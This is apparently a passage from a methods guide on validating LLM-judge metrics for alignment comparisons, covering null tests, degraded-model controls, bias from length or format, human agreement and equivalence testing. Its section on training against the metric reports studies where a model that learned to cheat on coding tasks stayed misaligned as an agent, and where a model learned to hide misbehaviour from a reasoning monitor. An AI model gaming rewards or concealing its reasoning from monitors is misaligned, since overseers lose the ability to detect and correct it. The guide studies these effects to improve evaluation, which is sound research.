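A judge that always declares a tie would pass the same-model test, so the team also needs to test the metric on differences it should find. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) used 102 prompts to test two judges, first on pairs of identical answers and then on pairs in which one answer was labelled better. Neither judge ever preferred one of two identical answers. The judges picked the better answer 82% and 87% of the time with neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% of the time with stricter ones. In an earlier experiment, stricter instructions had made one judge declare more ties, which removed both false and real preferences.

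A judge that is sensitive overall can also be weak on one kind of prompt. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, another judge passed when all 485 prompts were counted together. Under the strict instructions, however, it chose the labelled answer on only 58 of the 154 prompts about following instructions precisely.

A team can create known differences by degrading a model, for example by fine-tuning it on bad answers. Using an earlier checkpoint takes less work, but many DPO runs peak early, so the later checkpoint may be worse. Best-of-n sampling creates an improvement if an independent scorer chooses the answers. If that scorer and the judge are both biased toward long answers, the test will only confirm their shared bias.

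One degraded model is enough for a whole series of differences. Suppose the original model passes 60% of prompts and the degraded one 40%. Replacing a random tenth of the original's answers with degraded ones lowers its expected pass rate by 2 points, replacing a fifth lowers it by 4, and so on. The team compares each mixture with fresh answers from the original, repeats this on many random sets of 500 prompts, and plots how often the difference is significant. With a standard error of 2.4 points, the curve should look like this:

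| Share of degraded answers | True gap | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 5% |
| 10% | 2 points | 13% |
| 20% | 4 points | 38% |
| 30% | 6 points | 69% |
| 40% | 8 points | 91% |
| 50% | 10 points | 98% |

If the curve starts well above 5%, the metric is producing too many false positives. If it starts at 5% but rises more slowly than expected, the judge is missing some of the degradation or the noise is larger than the team assumed. Rescaling win rates to Elo points would make the gaps look larger but wouldn't improve the detection rate.

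When a team tests a metric by damaging answers, the kind of damage matters as much as the amount. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes controlled changes to prompts, answers and judging instructions. On 250 MT-Bench items with flaws written by one model, three judges lowered their grades for 53% to 69% of the flawed versions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rate but never lowered its grade for a formatting error. When another model wrote the flaws, detection rates across the study changed by 7.5 points on average. A team that claims its model has become more honest should therefore test the judge on answers that were made less honest, because a judge that notices missing requirements may still miss invented facts.

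### Changing only length, format or tone

For the opposite test, the team rewrites answers to change one surface feature, such as length, without changing the content. The metric's scores should hardly change. A benchmark with high separability can still fail this test, because it may be separating models by the length of their answers.

LLM judges often fail. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong judges remain susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) finds that the effects of formatting on Arena-Hard are generally large but differ widely between judges.

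A judge model that gives the same verdict when asked twice can still be unreliable. In comparisons of answers to search questions, Hassell and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on at most 0.4% of repeats, but on 14% to 16% of cases after edits that preserved the meaning. On MT-Bench, it was the most stable of the three judges under such edits but the least accurate.

To test whether the metric is biased, the team should measure how much edits shift the final result, separately for length, format and tone. The rate of changed verdicts doesn't show whether the changes favour one side. If an edit changes 60 of 500 verdicts, 30 in each direction, the win rate stays the same. If 50 of the changes favour the edited answers and 10 go against them, their win rate rises by 8 points. The team also has to check that the edits preserved quality. In one trial, MAWILE's planning model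 left out length changes because the grading instructions explicitly rewarded depth.

### Agreement with people on similar methods

The team also needs human judgments on prompts that played no part in building the metric or in estimating any correction for judge error.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, using thresholds set in advance. One of its measures is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

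κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The median was 0.217, far below the threshold of 0.6. If chance agreement is 50%, the median corresponds to agreement on 61% of verdicts and the threshold to 80%. The threshold was demanding, since human experts in the MT-Bench study agreed with one another only 81% of the time even without ties. Still, 61% agreement would leave a lot of judge error. Two cheap judges agreed with people better than two larger ones did, so a team can't assume that a more capable model is a better judge.

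The rankings of the nine systems looked better. Without the judge that agreed least, the median Kendall correlation was 0.778, which means 4 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. But each judge's correlation was within the range that random mistakes would produce, so nine systems were too few to tell from the rankings whether a judge was systematically biased.

A high correlation does not guarantee that a metric can rank similar methods. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about search systems. A more relevant test uses pairs of similar methods, ideally trained from the same base model, with enough human judgments of their answers to establish which method is better. Suppose the metric picks the better method in 14 of 20 independent pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so 20 pairs are barely enough to show that the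 metric beats chance on similar methods.

### Showing that two methods are equivalent

A test that finds no significant difference may simply be too weak. To claim that two methods are equivalent, a team first sets a margin m, the smallest gap that would matter. It then uses two one-sided tests, known together as TOST, to rule out a gap of m or more in either direction. With an observed gap D and standard error SE, both of these must exceed 1.645:

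(D + m)/SE and (m − D)/SE

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses the 5% level. Here is the same 2-point gap with three numbers of prompts, when the methods get different results on 30% of them and the margin is 5 points:

| Prompts | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
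|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.0 to 11.0 | no | no |
| 1,000 | −0.8 to 4.8 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 1.1 to 2.9 | yes | yes |

With 100 prompts, the team can't conclude anything, but with 10,000 it knows that one method is better by less than the team cares about. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a result close to the second case, with a 90% interval of 0.002 to 0.229 for a difference in ratings on a five-point scale. The interval is inside a margin of 0.25 and just excludes zero, although a 95% interval would include zero.

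Equivalence takes more prompts than many teams expect. If the methods are truly equal, the chance of establishing it is

power = 2 × Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For 80% power, m/SE has to be about 2.93, so

n = (2.93 × s/m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the methods across prompts. In the example, s² is about 0.30, so a 5-point margin needs about 1,030 prompts and a 3-point margin nearly 2,900. If the true gap isn't zero, the numbers are higher.

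Singh gives tables of required sample sizes for compressed models, but their formula uses a multiplier of 2.49 when it should use 2.93. The smaller multiplier allows for a miss at only one end of the range, so the tables provide about 60% power rather than the stated 80%. In one comparison, two compressed models differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, and Singh calculates that a 2-point margin would need 2,730 problems. The correct figure is about 3,780, which strengthens Singh's point that 1,000 were too few.

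The choice of margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the tests at 3 and 7. That reasoning doesn't carry over to two DPO variants, where 5 points would be a large difference. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) ties the margin to the variation among human annotators. This is easy to interpret, but more disagreement among annotators widens the margin and makes equivalence easier to claim. For alignment methods, the margin could be the smallest improvement that would justify switching to a new method.

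### A worked case: drift after fine-tuning

Kaplan applied most of these tests to a metric for changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not. The main measure is how often the tested model declines to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs, across 30 questions that are each worded six ways.

In the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every prompt twice. The two sets of answers differed significantly for two configurations on self-interest, one on acceptance of human oversight and none on harmful requests. That makes three significant differences in 120 comparisons, where six were expected by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the false-positive rate is unlikely to be much above 7%. For self-interest alone, two differences in 40 comparisons are compatible with a rate as high as 17%.

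The positive controls were models fine-tuned on 6,000 medical answers, of which a chosen share was subtly harmful. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. These are the changes in the rate of aligned answers on self-interest, in points:

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
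| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, the measured change grew steadily with the harmful share. The 25% result wasn't significant, but that comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. With reasoning on, the 75% model's 90% interval was −2.9 to 0.9, within the 5-point margin, so it passed the test for equivalence to the baseline. But the same model was 30 points less aligned when it answered without reasoning. An equivalence result therefore applies only to the settings tested.

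Models can also appear equivalent because most of their scores are near the top of the scale. A second judge graded the answers from 1 to 7, and with reasoning on, 97% of the baseline's answers got a 7. The 75% model differed from the baseline by 0.02 points, within the margin of 0.3, but the baseline's grades were already so high that there was little room to show an improvement. Before using a metric to claim equivalence, a team should check that it can detect a known difference at the same level of performance.

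Kaplan's study has two weaknesses as a validation. First, he calculated the equivalence bounds after the experiments. In his earlier study of inference optimisations, he had set a margin of 0.3 points and predicted the positive controls' results beforehand. (The measured losses there fell in the predicted order but were nearly twice as large as predicted.) Second, the human check was small. Kaplan labelled 20 answers himself, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more.

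The other recent studies cover fewer of the tests. Usami et al. and Hassell et al. examine judges, while Kübler et al. and Singh work with capability benchmarks. None of them checks a metric against alignment methods that people have already ranked, which would be the most useful test for choosing between DPO variants.

### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Suppose two methods are identical and a team tries ten useless metrics on them. To simulate this, draw ten random gaps with an average of zero and a standard error of 2.4 points, note the best result for the "new" method, and repeat many times. In the long run, the results are:

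| Metrics tried | Any significant difference | Significant result for the new method | Average best lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 5% | 2.5% | 0 points |
| Ten, with a correlation of 0.5 | 29% | 14% | 2.6 points |
| Ten, unrelated | 40% | 22% | 3.7 points |

Metrics computed from the same answers tend to be correlated, so the middle row is probably more realistic. Even then, a team that reports only its best metric is almost six times as likely to announce a significant improvement that doesn't exist.

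A milder version of this happens when any of several analyses can count as a positive result. Kübler and colleagues combine results across benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%. They highlight that their tests can detect a drop as small as 0.3%, for which the three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. None is below 0.0167, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, although the correction is stricter than necessary because the tests overlap.

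The remedy is to choose the metric on one set of methods, settle every detail, and then test it on another set. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven dimensions of behaviour. The overall score barely changed, but self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. He then wrote new questions for those two dimensions. On these, self-interest still fell clearly, by 12 points, but acceptance of oversight fell by only about 3, and that drop was not reliable. If he had reported only the first run, both drops would have looked like important findings.

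Retesting on new questions guards against a lucky result but not a biased metric. If the team chose a metric that rewards long answers, and its method writes long answers, the false lead will reappear on any set of prompts. The second set should therefore include other methods, some with known differences and some with none. Kaplan also tested a second model and a second topic, financial advice. On Llama, risky advice lowered the self-interest result by 41 points, but on Qwen with reasoning on, it lowered the result by only 6. When he excluded answers that took no position, the drop on Qwen shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant.

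### Training against the metric

A metric that passes all these tests can still stop working once developers train models to score well on it. The tests show that better answers usually score higher among ordinary models. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the easiest way to raise it may be something no ordinary model does. The constant answer that scored so well on AlpacaEval is an extreme example.

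Kaplan describes experiments that show how this can happen with safety. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat prompts then made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor detected misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and the model learned to misbehave while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

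Training against a metric can also be indirect. The judge may have labelled the training pairs, or the team may have used the metric to choose β, the learning rate or the final checkpoint. Using a separate judge for the final evaluation helps, though both judges may favour long answers. Testing on new types of task helps more, because the model hasn't been trained to do well on them.

Human labels collected during training can show when the metric starts to fail. Suppose the trained model's win rate over the starting model at three checkpoints is 58%, 65% and 71% according to the judge, but 56%, 58% and 55% according to people. With 500 human verdicts at each checkpoint, the fall from 58% to 55% could be noise. But the gap between the judge's win rate and the human one has grown from 2 points to 16, far more than noise would explain, so the team shouldn't count the later gains in the judge's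 win rate as improvements.

### What a paper should report

Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none released the individual results needed to check the claim. A paper that compares alignment methods should report:

- the judge's exact version and instructions, the prompts, when the team fixed the metric, and every other metric it tried
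- the number of training runs and tuning attempts for each method
- the gap between methods with a paired confidence interval, and the minimum detectable effect
- how many same-model comparisons the team ran and how many were significant
- the smallest known difference that the metric reliably detected, and how the team created it
- how far the result moved when only length, format or tone changed
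- agreement with people on similar methods
- the margin and the reason for it, if the paper claims equivalence
- any use of the metric or its judge in training, tuning or choosing checkpoints
- the answers and verdicts for every prompt.
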